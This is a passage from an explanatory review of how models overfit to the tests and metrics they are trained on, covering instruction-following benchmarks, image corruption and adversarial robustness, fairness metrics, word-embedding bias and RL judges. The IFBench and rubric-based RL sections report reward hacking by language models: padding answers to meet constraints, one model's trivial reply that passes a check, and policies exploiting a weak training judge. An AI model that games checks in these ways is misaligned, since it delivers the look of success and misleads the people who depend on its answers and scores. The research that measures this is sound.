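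An earlier experiment, *Checking HATECHECK* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), had a milder outcome. It trained BERT on part of a suite of 3,728 test cases for hate speech detectors, divided into 29 functionalities and 11 classes. Accuracy rose on held-out functionalities and on cases about held-out target groups, such as disabled people. It fell slightly on held-out classes, possibly by chance. But the models became significantly worse at detecting hate speech in real tweets, a loss that mostly did not show up in the held-out test results.

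Describing the tests to a model seems to carry less risk of overfitting than training on them. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), the researchers described each functionality in a sentence in the prompt, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer", but left out the sentence relevant to the case being tested. The gap between seen and unseen functionalities was much smaller than in the training experiments, and models with more than three billion parameters often improved on both. However, removing the relevant sentence usually made little difference, so the small gap may come from a general effect of the long prompt rather than the transfer of particular skills.

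### Language models that follow checkable instructions

Developers now train language models on tests at a much larger scale through reinforcement learning, in which a program or judge scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits instructions that code can at least partly check. If a user asks for a recipe in at most five sentences, a few lines of code can count the sentences, but they cannot tell whether the recipe is good. IFEval, a popular benchmark of such instructions, contains 25 kinds of constraint, and by 2025 even some small models scored above 80% on it.

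Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had overfitted to those 25 kinds of constraint. Their benchmark, IFBench, tests 58 others, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. These low scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose constraints that were meant to be challenging.

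Their own training experiment is more informative because it compares models before and after the training. They wrote 29 more kinds of constraint for training, combined them with the IFEval kinds, and rewarded models for each constraint they met. The results for Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, were:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints of kinds used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
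| IFBench | Constraints of unseen kinds | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General quality of answers, according to a judge model | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The score on unseen constraints rose by 19 points, so on this measure the model had learnt a skill that transferred. *VerIF* (2025) trained on five types of constraint and also found improvements on most unseen types, though the gains were larger on those five. Pyatkin and colleagues found, however, that the model did worse when the numbers in the training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, for example 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as matching, and often better.

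The serious loss was in the general quality of answers, which IFBench could not reveal because, like IFEval, it checks only the constraints. One prompt combined a word problem about a flower shop's profits with a minimum length and a list of required words. The trained model repeated the required words over and over.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a second reward. An answer that met a constraint received a bonus if a separate model rated its general quality highly, and a penalty otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, losing most of the gain on unseen constraints.

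Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the training in five setups with models of up to eight billion parameters. They measured how well answers met the constraints on IFBench, and used a judge model to score how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. On average, the constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Answer quality fell in every setup, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

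Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since a summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet will probably be worse. To test how much of the loss was necessary, Yoon and colleagues designed another reward, called CALIF. It uses the model from before the training to estimate how likely an answer would be if the request had no constraints. An answer gets a small bonus if this likelihood lies between those of two reference answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. If the likelihood is higher than both, the answer gets no reward at all, because rewarding likelihood without a limit had taught models to repeat predictable phrases.

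With CALIF, the average constraint score rose to 34.64 and answer quality was 4.59, slightly higher than before training. On prompts where the original model had failed the constraint and the trained one passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF, compared with 2.05 under the ordinary reward, so most of the loss seems avoidable. The comparison is not quite fair, since models trained with CALIF met fewer constraints overall and may have met the easier ones. CALIF improved on the original models on both measures, but neither CALIF nor the ordinary reward did better than the other on both.

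On three further benchmarks, which use written criteria and a judge instead of code, models trained with the ordinary reward beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with CALIF did so in 40. The smallest model, without its reasoning mode, met all the criteria on 18.1% of prompts in one benchmark before the ordinary training and on 12.4% afterwards. Limited coverage does not explain these losses, because they are in instruction following itself. The results may not extend to rewards based on written criteria. *LIFT* (2026) reports that two other projects found that the benefits of such rewards transfer to held-out benchmarks.

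Yoon and colleagues also found that released frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to give poorer answers. When asked to include exactly five numbers in a reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. The judges gave that reply 2 out of 10, but gave the same model 9.33 when it answered the request without the constraint. This pattern is only a correlation, because developers trained the models in many different ways. It still matters in practice because the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses only the IFBench constraint score to assess instruction following.

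### New corruptions for image classifiers

Image researchers encountered similar problems earlier. ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness to poor image quality, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, including noise, blur and artificial fog. Developers often improve their scores by adding altered images to the training set, a method called data augmentation. They normally leave out alterations that appear in the test, but that may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training on images made by laying several shifted copies of a picture over one another helped with motion blur, even though the training set contained no motion blur. Images made this way look much like motion-blurred ones.

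They then made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that least resembled those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that a classifier with only default augmentation made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. Because of this matching, which IFBench lacks, a lower score on the new set can't simply be the result of a harder test.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement over default: old set | Improvement over default: new set |
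|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

AugMix, which combines many ordinary image alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, scored equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage over the default classifier, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Both still beat the default classifier on average, so these averages show that ImageNet-C overstated the gains, but not that either method made the classifier worse.

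The results for individual corruptions are less reassuring. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Patch Gaussian reduced the average error on new corruptions from 27.1% to 23.8%. But it raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% on one of the ten, which imitates the colour fringes of a poor lens. AugMix cut the error on that corruption to 19.2%, so the increase came from the particular augmentation and was not an unavoidable effect of improving robustness.

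Mintun and colleagues concluded that researchers should hold out whole kinds of corruption for a final test, as they do with images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that this has become difficult because large image collections from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Training on these collections exposes a model to most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, even though nobody set out to optimise for the test. A good score may therefore reflect robustness or just exposure to those corruptions in training.

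Li and colleagues therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models that scored about equally well on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new test. Low scores on the new test are not evidence of overfitting, because they chose the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model could only guess. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so at least some of their robustness extends to images unlike those in their training data.

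### Attacks of a different type

Robustness to deliberate attacks is a separate problem. An attacker looks for the small change to an image most likely to fool the classifier. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images altered in this way. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained classifiers against one type of change and tested them on others.

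An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 95.7% of unaltered photographs but on none after an attack that changed every pixel slightly. Training against that attack raised accuracy under it to 71%. The classifier trained this way was only about 19% accurate under a different attack, which could change fewer pixels by larger amounts, and about 9% accurate under small rotations and shifts. The ordinary classifier scored 0% and 6% on these two tests, so neither score fell below the baseline. But a score that starts near zero can barely fall, so comparing it with the baseline can't reveal harm.

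Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to two types of change can conflict. In their example, the data has one strong clue to the correct label and many weak ones. An attacker who can change everything slightly can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, so a robust classifier must rely on the strong clue. If the attacker can instead make one large change, a robust classifier must ignore the strong clue, because the attacker can reverse it but not enough of the weak ones. With the attack sizes in their theorem, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label. As with fairness metrics when base rates differ, the conflict comes from the data, so no change of training method would remove it.

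The trade-off was less extreme on real images. A model trained on both pixel attacks was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could choose the more damaging one for each image. Without any trade-off, accuracy could have reached at most 66.2%.

In another experiment, Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against three attack types at once. It appeared more robust to two of them than it was, because the attack programs follow the gradient, which indicates how the classifier's error would change if a pixel changed slightly. The classifier had learnt to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Most pixels in MNIST are black, so slight changes to them had no effect, and the gradient couldn't guide the programs to larger changes that would succeed. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced accuracy to 52%. The held-out test in this case needed a new method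 of searching for damaging changes, but the permitted changes stayed the same.

### Robustness by class

All these figures are averages over the classes of object in the images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, broke down the effects of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes:

| Class | Error on ordinary images: before → after | Error under attack: before → after |
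|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

The average error on ordinary images also roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15.5%, so a single task score would have been enough to detect the loss. But the average error and robustness scores would not have shown that the classifier now misidentified a third of the cats, or that robustness improved almost four times as much for cars as for cats. The classes that were hardest to begin with lost the most accuracy and gained the least robustness.

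Xu and colleagues' figures show that the error of ordinary classifiers was already six times as high for cats as for cars, although they describe such gaps as negligible. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) states more carefully that ordinary training also produces gaps between classes and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

A fall in average accuracy could by itself widen the gap. Xu and colleagues tested this idea with a mathematical example of two equally common classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to recognise. The most robust straight-line boundary lies closer to the harder class than the most accurate one does. Moving the boundary there increases errors on the harder class but reduces them on the easier one, so a general decline does not explain the wider gap in this example. In the real experiment, accuracy on ordinary images fell for both harder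 and easier classes, so a general decline may still explain part of the gap.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the differences in robust accuracy between classes by giving weaker classes more weight in training and by adjusting the strength of the training attacks for each class. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews these remedies and cites differences of more than 30 percentage points.

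## Experiments that optimise a fairness metric

Most fairness metrics measure a gap between groups, like the gap in robustness between cats and cars. Developers can close such a gap without helping anybody, so a fairness experiment also has to measure how well the model works for each group.

### Three fairness metrics

Three definitions matter here:

- Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group.
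- Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) and the same false positive rate in every group.
- Calibration by group requires a risk score of 20% to mean a 20% risk in every group, and likewise for other scores.

A model can satisfy one fairness metric perfectly and fail another. In the supplement to a study of heart disease, Pfohl (2022) simulates three groups of patients whose risk scores have exactly the same distribution, so any cut-off selects the same share of each group and gives demographic parity. But under the simulation's formulas, a score of 20% means a true risk of 20% in the first group, 36% in the second and 4% in the third. If treatment is worthwhile above a true risk of 20%, the right cut-offs are scores of 20%, about 11% and about 45%. Doctors who used 20% for everyone would miss high-risk patients in the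 second group and treat low-risk patients in the third.

Calibration and equalised odds usually conflict when base rates differ, as in the COMPAS dispute. Developers who optimise for equalised odds may therefore have to give up accurate risk estimates.

### Equal error rates and patients' benefit

A fairness metric alone can make that sacrifice look like progress. The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes a heart disease model that Pfohl and others trained to have similar error rates across groups. Among patients who developed the disease, a measure of the difference between men's and women's risk scores fell from 0.0167 to 0.0059. The review counts this as fairer by that metric, but the drop does not show whether treatment would improve for either men or women.

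In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether a person would have a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. They used insurance claims from about 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no record of cardiovascular disease or statin use. Roughly four in five had died, started statins or left the insurer before the ten years ended, so the researchers gave extra weight to similar patients whose outcomes they knew.

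They compared results by sex, by five racial and ethnic categories, and by the ten combinations of the two. They also looked separately at patients with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis or chronic kidney disease. The base rates differed considerably. An estimated 8.3% of Asian patients and 13.6% of black patients had an event within ten years.

To judge whether patients would be better off, the researchers used net benefit, which counts the useful treatments and subtracts a penalty for the unnecessary ones. In its usual form it is

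net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, TP the number treated who would have had an event, FP the number treated who would not, and t the risk at which the benefits and harms of treatment balance. If t is 7.5%, about 12 unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one. If t is 20%, four do. Pfohl and colleagues used both values, because clinical guidelines use them as the lower limits of intermediate and high risk.

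For statins, they expressed net benefit in terms of events prevented. Their formula simplifies to

net benefit = r × s × (e − t)

where r is the proportion by which statins reduce risk (they estimated 27.5%), s is the share of patients treated, and e is the share of treated patients who would have had an event without the drug. Suppose that 40% of patients take statins, that 16% of those would otherwise have an event, and that t is 7.5%. Net benefit is then 0.275 × 0.4 × 0.085, or about nine events prevented per 1,000 patients after subtracting the harms of treatment.

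The first experiment compared ordinary training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in performance between groups, and concentrating on the group with the worst performance. Models trained the ordinary way usually ranked patients by risk at least as well as the alternatives in every group, and the penalties typically made the ranking substantially worse. Separate models and one version of worst-group training gave slightly more net benefit in some cases, but only because their estimates were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training for any group.

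The second experiment optimised equalised odds directly, by penalising differences in error rates across the ten combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The researchers tried five penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. As the penalty grew, these differences shrank towards zero, but the ranking of patients got steadily worse in every group. The two weakest penalties slightly improved calibration and hardly changed net benefit. The strongest penalty clearly reduced net benefit in every group.

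Strong penalties had this effect partly because they pushed all the risk estimates towards the average of around 11%. If every patient had an estimate of 11%, a threshold of 7.5% would put everybody on statins and a threshold of 20% would put nobody on them. Error rates would be identical in all groups, but the model would be useless for choosing whom to treat.

Changing the thresholds to correct for the distorted estimates recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the differences in error rates returned and were at least as large as under ordinary training. The purpose of this change in the experiment was to correct calibration, and it undid the equalised odds, although Roth and colleagues describe it as another way of optimising fairness. They treat net benefit as the task metric and equalised odds as the specification metric. On that reading, the strong penalties, but not the weak ones,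 caused specification overfitting.

Pfohl and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for advising against the penalties. If a model's estimates are accurate in every group and treatment works equally well at a given risk, the same threshold gives every group the most benefit. The group with more disease will then normally have higher true and false positive rates, as black patients did in the ordinary model. Equalising the rates means treating some people at the wrong level of risk. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a related result, that some recalibration of a risk score can increase its net benefit at a threshold if and only if the score is miscalibrated there.

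This advice assumes that doctors recorded heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, that clinics can treat everybody above the threshold, and that treatment has the same relative benefit and the same harm for every patient. The researchers also did not follow patients who were prescribed statins based on a model's predictions. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a model that gave all black women their group's average risk would be calibrated for them but could not identify those who most need treatment.

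Net benefit was a useful check here partly because no model was trained on it. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) proposes training directly on a smoothed version of net benefit. That may well produce better treatment decisions, but net benefit would no longer be a held-out metric.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In the following invented example, a screening model looks for a disease in 100 men and 100 women who have it:

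| Model | Men found | Women found | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 |
| Men levelled down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| Everybody worse off | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Trade-off | 78 | 78 | 0 | 156 |

The last three models all get a perfect score on a metric that measures only the gap, but their worst-group scores differ. The worst-group score stays at 70 when the men are levelled down, falls to 60 when everybody is worse off and rises to 78 in the trade-off.

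Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that fairness methods often made every group worse off. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as eyeglasses, and compared accuracy for people labelled male with accuracy for everyone else. The fairness methods included penalising the gap in true positive rates, showing the model more examples of rare groups, and adding artificial images to the training data. The researchers compared models trained with each method to models trained the same way without it.

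Every existing method that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered accuracy for both groups, on average over 13 attributes. Accuracy usually fell more in the better-off group, so the gap between the groups shrank. All but one of the methods also lowered the true positive rate, even though the main fairness metric compares true positive rates. Zietlow and colleagues point out that most papers on such methods report only overall accuracy and a fairness metric. Readers of those papers would see accuracy fall and fairness improve, and could easily assume that the worse-off group had gained.

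Zietlow and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the networks. A small model makes many mistakes even on its training data, so a penalty can shift mistakes from one group to another. A large image classifier makes almost none, so there is hardly any gap on the training data to penalise. The gap appears on new images because the model generalises better for one group than for the other. A penalty calculated on the training data cannot correct this directly, but it can disturb training enough to make the model worse for everybody. This can also narrow the gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has none.

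If a group does worse because the model generalises poorly to it, more varied training data for that group should help. Zietlow and colleagues therefore used an image generator to create new faces by blending similar ones, and used held-out photographs to decide which group's training data to add them to. The table gives averages over 32 attributes. In the four-group version, they divided people by sex and by whether they had the attribute.

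| Version | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 training images | 89.41% → 89.57% | 85.68% → 85.93% | 23.18 → 25.00 |
| Four groups, 160,000 training images | 87.37% → 85.77% | 61.74% → 68.06% | 21.99 → 12.27 |

With two groups, the worse-off group gained slightly while the gap widened, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model. But the gain was a quarter of a point, which may be noise. The gain with four groups was much larger, but worst-group accuracy was one of the metrics being optimised in this experiment. The researchers also reported each model at the point in training where its worst-group accuracy was highest, which may inflate both the before and after results.

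### Which losses are worth accepting?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down can rarely be justified. They blame it on the habit of measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. Developers can optimise only what they measure, so those who measure only this difference treat equality as the only value that counts, often without having decided to. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default".

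They object to levelling down on several grounds. In medicine and similar fields, it harms people for no good reason, since a missed cancer is bad for the patient whatever happens to other groups. It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and can stigmatise groups and weaken solidarity between them. It also misses a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged people, which is the aim of equality law and of most research on fairness.

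Mittelstadt and colleagues' last objection is that few theories of justice support making one group worse off to equalise results. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so neither has a reason to prefer finding 70 men and 70 women over finding 90 men and 70 women. People who value equality for its own sake do have a reason, but most egalitarians also value welfare and would have to weigh the 20 missed men against the smaller gap. The paper says that research on fair machine learning doesn't currently do the measurement or analysis needed to justify choosing the smaller gap.

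They propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. If the screening model had to find at least 75% of cases in each sex, only the trade-off model in the example would pass. The original model would fail, so developers would have to find more of the cases in women. The rule would also need a limit on false alarms, because a model could meet the minimum by flagging everybody.

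Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to levelling down applies only to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. The trade-off model finds four fewer cases in total but eight more among women, and many people would accept that. Many would also accept Zietlow and colleagues' result with four groups, where overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points and worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3.

A loss may also be unavoidable when resources are limited. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers a clinic that can't treat everybody who would benefit, a case Pfohl and colleagues' advice excludes. If the clinic had enough capacity, using the best model for each group would also maximise the total benefit. Because it doesn't, it has to raise the threshold for treatment above the ideal level. Raising it less for the worst-served group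 helps that group but reduces the total benefit. The paper recommends plotting the Pareto frontier between total net benefit and the net benefit of the worst-served group, to show how much of one the clinic gives up for the other.

### Fairness constraints on new data

Developers sometimes set a fairness metric as a constraint, such as requiring that one group's rate of positive predictions be at least 80% of another's. The model may overfit in the ordinary sense, meeting this requirement on the training data but missing it on new cases. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, say that developers should expect slight violations of this kind.

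The usual way to impose a constraint is to minimise

error + λ × violation

where λ is a weight that training increases as long as the model violates the constraint. Once the model satisfies it on the training data, the pressure stops, even if the model has done so by memorising individual cases. Cotter and colleagues split the data in two. One half trains the model, and the other determines λ, so the pressure continues until the model satisfies the constraint on cases that it hasn't learnt from directly.

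They proved that, for idealised versions of this method, the violation on the second half and the violation on new data differ by at most the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of constraints and n is the number of cases in the second half. The size of the model doesn't affect this limit, although it would if the same data were used for both purposes. Halving the limit takes about four times as many cases, and adding a constraint for another subgroup raises the limit.

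Cotter and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on artificial data designed to cause overfitting. The models had to tell which of two overlapping clusters a point came from, while finding at least 97% of the positive cases. Training handles this constraint in the same way as it would a fairness metric. Over ten random splits of the data, the new method consistently came closer to meeting the constraint on test cases than a method that used all the training data both to fit the model and to enforce the constraint. It was slightly less accurate, as might be expected when the model learns from half as many cases. The improvement was largest for the most complex network and smallest for a simple linear model.

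Cotter and colleagues kept a third set of data for the final test because the second half of the data helps to shape the model. Even with their method, a model could meet an equal-odds constraint as well on new patients as on those in the training data, and still make worse predictions for everyone.

### A bias score that fell while the bias remained

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and place words with similar uses close together. Because they learn from ordinary text, they also pick up stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by how far its vector points towards "he" rather than "she":

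bias(w) = w · (he − she)

They then removed this component from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that largely avoided this component. Both methods optimised the bias score directly and preserved performance on standard tests of word similarity.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, applied held-out metrics to the finished embeddings. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In one test, a program sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without knowing which gender each word had originally leaned towards. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test. Gonen and Goldberg also measured how closely a word's original bias score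 correlated with the share of male-leaning words among its neighbours.

| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before → after | Zhao and colleagues: ordinary → new embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |

Every result improved, but not by much. Since no other metric got worse, this is an inflated gain, like the one in Texas reading scores, and not specification overfitting. The methods removed the one symptom that the bias score measured but left most of the pattern that had caused it.

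Gonen and Goldberg argue that information about gender could cause harm because a program for screening job applications could learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs, even if none of those words points towards "he". They did not build such a program, so their tests show that discrimination remained possible but do not measure how much would occur. Two of the tests also used only the most biased words, whose gender is presumably easiest to recover.

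### Language models that treat everybody alike

Many bias tests for language models change the group mentioned in a question and check that the answer stays the same. This works for loan applications, but equal treatment is not always fair or accurate. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening, where risk differs between racial and ethnic groups. If a screening model ignored race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one that would probably do more harm than good.

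In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that a model could pass 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models by never distinguishing between groups. They wrote eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. Four benchmarks mainly test facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews. The other four involve values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

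They calculated two scores:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

For example, a model might correctly answer 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups, and wrongly distinguish between groups in 200 of the questions that don't. Its DiffAware score would be 0.6 and its CtxtAware score would be 600/800, or 0.75. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

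The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on established bias tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models tended to have higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Because the study compared finished models, it can't show that training against bias caused the low scores. The models may never have been good at such questions. Some of the answers are debatable, particularly on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

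Another of their experiments gives better evidence of cause and effect. They added instructions from earlier research on reducing bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, and compared each model's answers with and without them. On three of the larger models, the instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, with a benchmark on asylum claims as the main exception. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said, once given the instructions, that neither sex was. This experiment did not train the models, but the instructions were aimed at the kind of equal treatment that standard bias tests reward. If the same instructions also raised a model's score on such a test, that would be a case of specification overfitting, though models that already score close to 1 have little room to improve.

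*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to treating everyone the same when a question requires them both to find a relevant difference and to judge its importance. The researchers split the task into two steps, asking the model first to identify relevant differences and then to decide. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision directly, even when the researchers strengthened the direct prompt by simulating leaked test questions. This study also changed only the prompts, but it suggests that a low score can reflect a default to equal treatment more than missing knowledge.

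Developers who optimised for difference awareness would face the same problem in reverse. When Wang and colleagues told models to pay more attention to group differences, DiffAware rose but CtxtAware fell, because the models also began to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

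## Experiments that follow several judges during reinforcement learning

Comparing a model only before and after training can miss a score that rises and then falls. Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning therefore often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and have two or more judges grade each checkpoint's answers. The training judge's grades serve as the reward. A reference judge, usually a stronger and more expensive model, is used only for evaluation. It should measure quality better than the training judge, but it also makes mistakes.

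### The overoptimisation curve

This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model (a network that scores answers) because human ratings are expensive. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised language models against a proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

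Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula closely:

gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. If the formula held that far, the gain would be gone once d reached about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

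A common safeguard is to penalise KL divergence during training. In these experiments the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Using a larger language model didn't prevent the problem either. Larger models performed better overall and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as wide as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence.

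*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime where the true reward falls as the proxy score rises. If the gold score counts as a second specification metric, training past the gold score's peak is specification overfitting, even though the model may still be better than it was before training. In this design, the gold score is the true reward by definition, because the proxies learnt from its labels. Researchers who study real judges have no true reward to compare them with.

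### Rubrics as rewards

Code cannot check whether a long answer to a medical question is good. Developers therefore often give the training judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for that particular question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

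All the criteria in the training data described desirable things, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 3 gets a reward of 0.7.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, in four runs, one for each combination of question type (medical or science) and training judge (weak or strong). The reference judges were a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and they used the same rubrics as the training judges. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the reference judges on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both but costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

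### The exploitation rate

When the training judge's score rises, some of the new credit is for real improvement and some is for answers that the judge should have rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two with an exploitation rate. They take the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit 25 training steps earlier, and calculate

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

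If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria that split the panel do not count as exploited, which keeps the estimate low.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 63% → 75% |
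| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without the model getting worse. It is a share of new credit, so it also goes up when real improvements run out and the judge's mistakes stay as common as before. By the panel's rubric scores, both models finished better than they started, though the later training did a little harm. In medicine, with the weak training judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it went from 0.302 to 0.357 and then to 0.353.

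The medical models showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each of the four models only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between them. But the rise in exploitation does not seem limited to small models. When they repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger models earned higher scores from the panel.

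The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the two made similar kinds. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a recommendation without the required explanation of a second point. In 35% it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the precise claim. Language models did this sorting too, so the percentages are approximate.

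### How good is the reference panel?

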